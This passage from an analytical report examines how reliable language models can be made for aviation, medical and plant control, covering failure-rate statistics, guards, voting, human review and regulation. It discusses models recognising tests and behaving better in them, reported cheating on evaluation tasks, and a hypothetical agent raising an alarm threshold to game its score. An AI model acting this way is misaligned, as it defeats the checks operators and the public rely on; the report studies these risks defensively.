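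A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, the range that matters for safety-critical systems. It examines a method that splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, so the method can estimate the probability of much rarer events. This works only if the two parts vary independently, but the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, so its estimates can be biased.

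So far, Wu and Hilton's approach applies only to individual word fragments and to inputs that someone has defined mathematically. An agent's dangerous failure may take dozens of steps and depend on how a plant responds. Nobody can write down the distribution of situations in a real plant in the form these methods require.

### When the trials do not represent real use

Every bound given so far assumes that the test cases match the operational profile, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate from one environment to another. Suppose a model fails in 10% of difficult cases and never in easy ones. If 1% of the test cases are difficult, its failure rate in testing is 0.1%. At a site where 10% of cases are difficult, the same model has a failure rate of 1%. o3's cheating rates on METR's two sets of tasks differed by more than tenfold.

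Updating the model raises a similar problem. A fix for one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make the system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the new version for a long time without a failure. Even a small amount of further training changes weights that affect all of a language model's behaviour, so it is hard to argue that the old results still apply. If a provider replaced its model every three months, a customer would need to run 137 copies continuously to collect the 300,000 failure-free hours for SIL 1 before the next replacement.

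*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's contract with Nolla, lets Nolla or the office amend the proposal and safety protocol only if all parties sign. A new version of the model deserves at least as much attention as a new protocol, because the results from patients already treated are evidence about the old version.

Developers can also mislead themselves by retraining and retesting a model until a test shows no failures. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. If retraining left that rate unchanged, the model would still have a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 tests.

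Similar trials also provide less evidence than independent ones. The 219 emergencies in AeroCopilotBench are 73 tasks run three times each. If a model always did the same thing on the same task, the repeats would add nothing, and a record with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 4% instead of 1.4%. When results on the same task are only partly correlated, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of 0.5, the 219 trials count as about 110 independent ones, and the upper bound is 2.7%.

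This greatly weakens the case for testing the emergency assistant in two days. A developer could reach 30,000 episodes by running each of the 73 tasks 411 times. That would show the model hardly ever fails on those tasks, but would give little evidence about how it does on others. To support a claim about emergencies in general, the developer would need thousands of different ones, drawn in proportion to how often they happen in flight.

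Grading errors also affect the bound. If a grader misses one failure in six, the bound rises by a fifth, even when the misses are random.

The most problematic assumption is that the model acts the same way in a test as in real use. When GPT-5.2 reviewed records of its own runs, it recognised at least 98.9% of standard test runs as tests. Suppose a model could recognise tests equally well while it worked, behaved perfectly in every test it recognised, and misbehaved in 1% of all other tasks. In a test of 3,000 trials, it would fail to recognise about 33, and there is a 72% chance that it would misbehave in none of them. If so, the developer would report a failure rate below 0.1%, although the rate in real use was about ten times higher.

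A larger test would not correct this. With 30,000 trials, the developer would expect about three failures and estimate the rate at 0.011%, roughly a ninetieth of the true rate. The bias can also go the other way. Gemini 3 Pro often argued that harm in a simulation did not matter, and a model that reasons this way might behave better in real use than in tests. A model that misbehaved very rarely could also pass a test of any fixed size, whether or not it recognised the test.

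Replaying real work, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks, makes a test harder for a model to recognise and gives a more realistic mix of cases. It works best for situations with plenty of records. An airline has records of millions of hours of ordinary flight to replay, but of very few engine fires.

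## Whether a reliable system can be built around an unreliable model

Safety standards set limits for whole systems, and engineers routinely build reliable systems from parts that fail fairly often. A language model that fails often might therefore be acceptable if the rest of the system stopped its failures from doing harm. This is the best objection to comparing a model's own failure rate with 10⁻⁹. In the formula n × p × d × u, engineers would accept a high p and make u, the chance that nothing stops a dangerous failure, extremely small. They could try to do this with a guard that blocks unsafe commands, several models that vote, or a human supervisor.

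### A guard that blocks unsafe commands

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce run-time assurance, in which a guard checks an unverified controller's commands and replaces the unsafe ones. The unverified controller in the F-16 was the pilot, but a language model could also fill that role.

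The best-known version is the simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller to use. At the hypothetical water plant, the agent would be the high-performance controller. The safe controller could be a short program that starts the standby pump, and the monitor would track the water level.

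The monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit, because harm can become unavoidable before it occurs. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. A vehicle that can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from an obstacle is safe only while its speed is at most √(2ad). Suppose the water at the plant rises 2 centimetres a minute and the standby pump takes ten minutes to start. The monitor must start the pump by the time the water reaches 3.8 metres. If it waits until 3.9 metres, where the agent set the alarm, the tank will overflow in five minutes, before the pump is running.

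This design is attractive mainly because engineers can verify the guard without understanding the model. Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying the guard does not get harder as the main controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. A plant could then accept a new model every three months without collecting hundreds of thousands of failure-free hours each time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that, with suitable checks at run time, even the backup controller need not be verified in advance. In the paper's simulations, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of F-16s, but the checks prevented collisions.

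### How good the guard would have to be

Suppose a model issues one unsafe command every 100 hours (10⁻² per hour), and the guard misses one in 1,000 of them, which is the limit for SIL 3. Unsafe commands get through at a rate of 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The guard reduces the rate by a factor of 1,000, but it is still 10,000 times the aviation limit.

| Guard fails on | Harmful commands per hour from this model | Unsafe commands a model could issue within the 10⁻⁹ limit |
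|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 10 (SIL 1 limit) | 10⁻³ | One in 100 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 (SIL 3 limit) | 10⁻⁵ | One in a million hours |
| 1 in 100,000 (bottom of the SIL 4 band) | 10⁻⁷ | One in 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 million (beyond SIL 4) | 10⁻⁹ | One in 100 hours |

To reach 10⁻⁹ with this model, the guard could fail only once in ten million demands, a rate 100 times lower than the lowest in the SIL 4 band. Strictly, the per-demand bands are for functions that act no more than once a year, and this guard would act about 88 times, so the hourly scale applies. SIL 4 on that scale allows up to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, so only a guard with the lowest failure rate in the band would meet the aviation limit. The FAA's rule on single failures would be another obstacle, because if the model issues unsafe commands every few days, one failure of the guard is enough to cause a catastrophe.

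The required failure rate is much easier to meet for less demanding jobs. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is at the upper limit of SIL 1, so a mediocre model with a good guard could do work that the model could not do alone. Improving the model still helps, because it then issues fewer unsafe commands that the guard could miss. Hobbs and colleagues also say that a guard does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

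### What a guard can express

A guard needs a quantity it can measure, a limit that someone can state in advance, and a safe action it can take by itself. Hobbs and colleagues write each safety requirement as an inequality, such as keeping two aircraft at least 30 metres apart. The safe action might be stopping a car or flying a plane in circles. The guard also needs an accurate model of how the equipment behaves, and its guarantees become invalid if the real system departs significantly from that model. This requirement was unusually easy to meet for the guard that blocked unsafe switching in the simulated power grid, because it had access to the grid's true state.

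In medicine, a guard could cap the rate of an infusion or block a drug on a patient's allergy list, but it could not detect a wrong diagnosis or a plausible note that left out something the patient said. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) makes a similar distinction for agents that manage cloud computing, between guards, which usually enforce formal limits on a system's state, and checks on whether an agent has misunderstood its task, which remain probabilistic.

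Omissions are especially hard to catch, because a guard that only inspects commands can't detect a missing one. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as email, customer service and finance. Leaving out a required tool call accounted for 52% to 57% of the stronger models' failures. Adding three rule-based checks, including one for skipped steps, recovered 19.9% of failures, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

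Removing a fifth of failures is useful in an office, but it reduces risk by a factor of only 1.25, and SIL 1 requires a factor of at least 10. The checks were a proof of concept, though, and better rules might remove more failures. (Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes one of the three agent frameworks they tested.) Still, the result suggests that the large risk reductions in the table are realistic only for hazards that engineers can define as precisely as a water level.

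### Redundancy and voting

One response to an inadequate guard is to add another. Two guards that each miss one command in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if they failed independently. Similarly, if three models vote on each decision and each is independently wrong with probability p, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.03% for p = 1%.

The calculation changes greatly if some failures have a common cause. Engineers often allow for this by assuming that a fixed fraction of each part's failures affects all the parts at once. The last column of this table uses a fraction of 10%.

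| Number of models voting | Chance that most are wrong, if independent | Chance if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 11 | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |

If eleven models each fail once in 100 decisions and their failures are independent, a majority vote among them will be wrong less than once in a billion decisions. But if all the models share a tenth of their failures, the system's error rate never falls below one in 1,000, however many models it has, and nearly all the improvement comes from the first three.

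Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the independence assumption on human programmers. They asked students at two universities to each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

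Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The shared faults mostly came from subtle misunderstandings. For example, more than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees.

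About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common misconceptions, in which case the faults that survive testing are the ones that programs are most likely to share. Voting among thoroughly tested models would then be less likely to catch the remaining faults. Knight and Leveson caution that they studied one small program, and they do not conclude that redundancy is useless. Butler and Finelli argued that even larger experiments could not establish that programs fail independently at the strictest reliability requirements.

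*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using the original specification and varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on the same inputs.

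The researchers also calculated how every possible trio would have done in a majority vote:

| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Trios |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Ron and colleagues present this as strong evidence that voting is useful, and voting clearly protects against an unusually bad program. But one program caused more than half of the failures, and discarding it would have cut the mean to 173. The actual mean for trios was roughly 400 times higher than the mean of about 0.3 that they would have had if the programs had failed independently.

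### Shared errors between language models

Language models also tend to make the same mistakes when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. This suggests that the problem may get worse as models improve.

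The 60% figure matters most for systems that compare two answers and go to a safe state if they differ. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway system that turned the signals red when its two programs disagreed. Such a system is dangerous only when both programs make the same mistake, which language models seem to do more often than chance would suggest. The figure does not measure how often two models are both wrong.

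A model that checks another model's work has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that when one model graded others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company, so checking a model's work with another model from the same company is less reliable than it appears.

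*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often all the models in a large group fail together. A vote cannot choose the right answer if no model gives it. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models from 21 providers failed on 17 (5.2%). Correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2%, so measuring pairs alone would underestimate how often the whole group fails. With only 17 such problems, the true share could be between 3% and 8%, and some of the failures could come from errors in the answer key. Safety-critical decisions may also be easier than competition mathematics. Even so, a minimum failure rate of a few percent is far above one in a billion.

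### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive result in favour of voting. A system called MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves one disk at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. MAKER prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, separately for each move and kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

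If the model gives the right answer with probability p and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise, the chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is:

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

The model's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000 per move, so without voting it would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives an error rate of about one in a billion per move and a 99.9% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake, which MAKER did.

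By the rule of three, a million correct moves show only that MAKER's error rate is below about three in a million, not that it is one in a billion. That is still a real achievement for a model that would otherwise have failed within a few thousand moves, and it raises the question of why voting worked so much better here than in the other experiments.

Several conditions helped. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Each step was tiny, and the prompt contained everything the model needed for it. Each step also had only one right answer, so a program could compare votes exactly. The system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these tended to come from reasoning that had gone wrong. Errors were almost independent under these conditions. When the researchers ran 10,000 steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Even so,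 one step took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason.

Voting also helps only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model is right only 40% of the time on some kind of step and usually makes the same mistake, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its success rate on that step to 23%. A shared misconception would have this effect. For example, copies of a model that wrongly closes the Piper's cowl flap would all vote to close it, and their agreement would make the wrong answer look convincing.

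Meyerson and colleagues leave open how many important tasks people can split into such steps. An ordinary program can solve Towers of Hanoi, and an engineer would probably use one wherever the right answer at every step is so clear. A model is most useful for tasks that nobody has reduced to simple rules, but for those tasks it is harder to compare votes or to know that the right answer is the one the model is most likely to give.

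### Human supervision

Human review is a less independent check on a model's decisions than it seems. People and models presumably make different mistakes, but the reviewer usually sees the model's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

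| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists failed to catch wrong suggestions more than half the time. HSE's assumption that an operator misses one alarm in ten is optimistic by comparison. The tasks are different, though, because an alarm alerts the operator to a problem, while a wrong suggestion gives the person checking it false reassurance.

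Some of these mammograms may have been hard to read anyway, but the suggestions probably did harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without advice. It also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help, sometimes increasing trust in wrong recommendations.

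People can also fail to act because the system did not prompt them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these omission errors, and calls it a commission error when a person follows wrong advice. Omission errors are a particular concern with language models, since most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study of medical advice were omissions.

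Rare errors make supervision more tedious. A supervisor who had to approve every decision of the process agent described earlier would see about one dangerous error every 21 eight-hour shifts. If the supervisor caught half of them, the rate of harmful failures would fall from 6 × 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻³ per hour, still far above the target of 10⁻⁹.

A supervisor also needs time and the means to act. In the F-16 incident, an instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and called three times for the student to recover, but the student was unconscious. The automatic system took over at about the time of the third call.

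Human supervision of a model works better for slow processes and for mistakes that someone can undo. Supervision may also work better when the model checks the person, as with the tool that reduced clinicians' errors in Nairobi.

### When the model is trained against the check

The calculations so far assume that the model's failures are independent of failures in the safeguards meant to catch them. Reward hacking breaks this assumption. Suppose the pump at the water plant is worn out 1% of the time and the alarm is broken 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. The plant then has a worn pump and no working alarm 0.01% of the time. But an agent scored on how few alarms sound raises the alarm's threshold when a worn pump keeps setting it off. The two failures could then coincide up to 1% of the time, 100 times as often.

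Training can do the same to a guard that the agent cannot alter. If the guard blocks 999 of every 1,000 kinds of unsafe command that would raise the score, only the kind it misses earns a reward in training, so the model becomes more likely to issue it. If that kind eventually made up half of the model's unsafe commands, the guard would miss one in two instead of one in 1,000. If the model still issued an unsafe command every 100 hours, the rate of harm would rise from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻³ per hour. The guard would not have changed since engineers tested it, but the test would no longer represent the commands it receives.

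Logs and human reviewers have the same problem when they contribute to the score. Voting does not help much here, because copies of a model that learned an exploit from a flawed score will probably all vote for that exploit.

The remedy is to separate the check from both the agent and the training signal. At the plant, the agent would have no tool that could change the alarm threshold, the second level gauge or its recorder, and nobody would use the gauge's readings to calculate a reward. Training could then teach the agent to reduce the number of alarms, but not to make the gauge's readings look good. If the agent found a shortcut, the alarm count would fall while the gauge continued to show high water, and the operators would see the difference. Run-time assurance already enforces safety separately from a controller's other objectives. Hobbs and colleagues value this separation mainly because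 it makes verification easier, but it also makes the guard's measured failure rate more likely to remain accurate.

The drawback of keeping a measurement out of training is that the most trustworthy measurement is also the one developers would most like to train on. Developers can also undo this separation by accident if they keep adjusting the agent until the measurement shows good results, because they are then optimising against it by hand. They can limit this by using one set of measurements for development and another for deciding whether the system is safe enough to use.

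The guard's response after it blocks a command also matters. In the system Naik and colleagues tested, the guard explained what was wrong and let the agent try again. That is sensible when an agent has forgotten to fill in a field, but it gives an agent pursuing a score several attempts at the same check. For dangerous commands, a safer choice is a latched system, as Hobbs and colleagues call it, in which the backup controller takes over and stays in control until a specified condition is met.

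Even a perfect, fully separate guard enforces only the limits that someone has written down. If the agent kept the tank from overflowing by cutting off the supply to the plant's customers, a guard on the water level would not stop it. The engineers would have to foresee this and add a second limit, on the supply.

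## How regulators and developers set limits for language models

No aviation, medical or infrastructure regulator has published a maximum failure rate for a language model. The existing limits apply to the whole aircraft, device or plant, and regulators are mostly trying to decide what evidence could show that a system containing a model meets them.

### Aviation

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA acknowledged that aviation had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, and set priorities for developing one. The roadmap separates models whose behaviour is fixed before use from models that keep learning in service. Most language models would belong to the first group, since their weights stay the same between updates. The roadmap is a plan for developing rules, so it does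 not approve either kind of model for any class of failure condition.

The FAA also gave no dates, whereas EASA expects AI to assist pilots this decade and fully autonomous airliners to arrive around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss a route to certification early, and to take a direct part in such projects because they are novel. A manufacturer would presumably have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project separately. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning for uses such as flight control and collision avoidance.

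EASA has gone further and proposed rules. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI by how it shares work with people. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorting sensor data after a flight |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | Suggesting the next step of an emergency procedure |
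| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Setting the switches while the captain supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention | Flying with no pilot watching |

These levels are separate from the development assurance levels A to E, which depend on how bad a failure could be. A Level 1 assistant could still contribute to a catastrophe if a pilot followed its advice. The models in the simulated cockpit emergencies were probably at Level 2, or at Level 3 if a captain who says nothing further does not count as overseeing the model.

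EASA published its proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and models trained by supervised learning (from labelled examples) or unsupervised learning (from unlabelled data). They leave generative AI, which includes language models, for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The proposed rules would therefore not yet offer a way to approve a language model.

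In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its AI concept paper for comment. It adds coverage of Level 3 AI, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit facts and rules. An unofficial essay, *EASA AI Concept Paper* (2026), reports that the issue also covers language models. But a concept paper is technical guidance that comes before rulemaking, and EASA still listed language models among the "emerging technologies" to be discussed at a conference that September.

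EASA is clearer about the safety target. It says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", so the 10⁻⁹ limit stays and manufacturers have to provide more evidence. The amount of evidence depends on the risk and on how much people rely on the output. A tool may need no qualification if someone verifies its output fully and independently. If people use the output in safety work without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. This seems sensible, but much depends on whether the check is independent. The radiologists who accepted wrong suggestions were also checking the AI's output, and EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

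Neither agency has a finished industry standard to rely on. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019, and its main project is ARP6983/ED-324, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. It would play roughly the role that DO-178C plays for ordinary software. SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee has concentrated on models that learn from examples before deployment and then stay fixed, so it is doubtful that a language model trained with reinforcement learning would qualify.

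EUROCAE's description of AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other avionics software, is a little misleading. A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input unless its developers add random sampling, which they can usually switch off. Switching it off would not solve a harder problem that EASA raises, which is that it may be impossible to describe a trained model's behaviour fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones.

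### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its medical purpose, whether or not it contains a language model. The agency has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. One of these is UpDoc's diabetes app, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. The company announced the clearance the following June. UpDoc describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software in which language models talk to patients, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026).

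The app helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* explains that a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings by voice, text or connected meter, and the software calculates the dose from the clinician's settings. Steptoe adds that a fixed algorithm does this calculation and the language model handles only the conversation.

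This design keeps the model away from the most dangerous decision, but the model still records the readings that the algorithm uses. Suppose a patient says "seventy" and the model records 170. The algorithm would correctly calculate a dose for the wrong reading, and extra insulin at a blood glucose of 70 could be dangerous. The clinician's maximum dose would limit the harm but not prevent it.

The FDA's summary gives no error rate for the conversation, does not mention a language model, and marks clinical studies as "not applicable". UpDoc submitted software documentation, including test results and a risk analysis, and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. For this kind of clearance, a manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dosing system called d-Nav. The clearance is therefore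 weak evidence that the FDA has accepted any particular failure rate for a language model. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's claim unless only the dosing algorithm counts as regulated.

The FDA also approved a plan for future changes to the app, such as new languages and new ways to enter data. Every change must keep the "deterministic insulin dosing logic", and the changed software must pass all its tests. A 100% pass rate is stronger evidence when the tests are more numerous and varied.

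For devices in which the model does more, the FDA has so far only asked questions. The agency stresses that its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and proposes no policy. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

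The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices would rate each function by how independently it acts, from giving general information to acting unsupervised, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice to a patient on adjusting insulin ranks high even though it is only information, and adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the rating.

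*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, but they match only loosely. In the formula n × p × d × u, independence mostly affects u, the chance that nobody stops a failure, and the second scale is about the harm that follows. Neither scale measures p, the model's own failure rate, which would have to come from testing.

The FDA suggests testing a device somewhat as doctors are tested. The developer would first run benchmarks on the finished product to check, for example, whether it sends patients to hospital when it should, whether repeated runs agree and, for agents, whether a person approves irreversible actions. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, so a device could not pass by flagging every patient. Clinical confirmation would follow, which could range from tests on past cases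 to a randomised trial.

Innolitics' list of ten benchmark topics does not include reward hacking, although the topic for agents covers whether the model plans within safe limits. The FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would make devices easier to compare but would give every developer the same score to train against. The agency acknowledges that public test questions can leak into training data.

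When an answer has no single correct form, the FDA raises the possibility of comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". This is very different from aviation's approach. In the Nairobi clinics, reviewers found potentially severe harm in 9% of clinical officers' first notes, so a model could match ordinary practice and still make serious errors in several percent of cases. That may be a fair standard for a tool that supports the same clinicians, but it would be a poor one for an infusion pump, which already has to be much more reliable than a person.

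The sample size is an open question, and Lenz expects it to be a difficult one. Lenz also objects that the FDA does not discuss how a developer should set the requirements that would determine the pass marks. This gap seems more basic, because nobody can choose a sample size before deciding which failure rate is acceptable.

The most contested idea is that the FDA might accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after release. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly supports this, arguing that a trial before release measures one version of a model on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them.

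Innolitics is right that monitoring finds problems that trials miss, but it finds them only after patients have been exposed to them. If clinicians review a random 5% of outputs and recognise every serious error they see, an average of about 20 serious errors will have occurred by the time they find the first. That might be tolerable for skin cream, but not for stroke treatment.

One way to review more outputs is to have another language model judge them. The FDA says it would still expect such a judge to be independent, which Innolitics reads to mean independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. That may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies share errors.

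Under its *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, which covers digital devices in general, the FDA may let selected manufacturers supply a product before authorisation while they collect data on its performance. The agency expects to choose up to about ten US manufacturers in each of four areas of care. The devices must not have the potential to pose a serious risk, clinicians must supervise the treatment, and the manufacturers are expected to apply for authorisation later.

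### Plants and infrastructure

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partners in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance advises that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, meaning the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The advice is not binding, but an operator who follows it does not need to prove a failure rate for the model, because safety does not depend on the model's decisions.

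At the invented water plant, following this advice would have meant not giving the agent a tool to change the alarm threshold. Starting the standby pump is a less clear case, because it is routine on most days but a safety action when the tank is nearly full. The operators would have to decide how to classify it before giving the agent control.

Nuclear regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain set out shared principles in 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to judge a system by the consequences of its failure and by how much autonomy it has, nearly the same scales the FDA later proposed. The paper is advisory and does not license any system. Under its principles, a model that drafts maintenance reports would get very different treatment from one that moves control rods, even if both were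 copies of the same model.

The EU's legally binding AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. One of its examples is monitoring water pressure, so an agent in charge of a water alarm could well qualify. The agent's provider would have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and declare the system's accuracy. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and acceptable remaining risk, but sets no number for either. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, both backed a delay to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Aviation comes under separate rules from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

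Engineers who work with safety integrity levels have their own guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, sorts AI in two ways. The first is by technology:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II covers AI that does not fully fit those standards, but for which engineers can identify other methods that reduce the risk enough.
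- Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known.

The second classification is by use, and ranges from AI that makes decisions inside a safety function to AI that is separated well enough to have no effect on one. An intermediate category covers AI that is outside the safety function but affects how often that function has to act, such as the agents in the simulated acetone plant, whose mistakes sometimes led to shutdowns. A large language model probably belongs in Class III today, since nobody can trace its behaviour to requirements or test it across its whole range of inputs. The report would then offer no accepted way to use it inside a safety function, but would allow it elsewhere in a plant if it stayed separated from that function.

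A technical report contains only advice, so nobody can certify a product against it. The planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in road vehicles.

### Developers' own thresholds

AI developers have written frameworks for risks that these regulators mostly do not cover, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The developers usually state the risk in words. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

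The FAA's guidance also describes risk in words, but it backs each term with a number. Without such a scale, an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic's change meant the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. A number would also need a stated exposure, because a 1% risk per model released and a 1% risk per year are different claims for a company that releases several models a year.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and the "Critical" threshold if it could open new ones. These thresholds describe what a model can do and determine which safeguards OpenAI must have, but they don't set how often the safeguards may fail.

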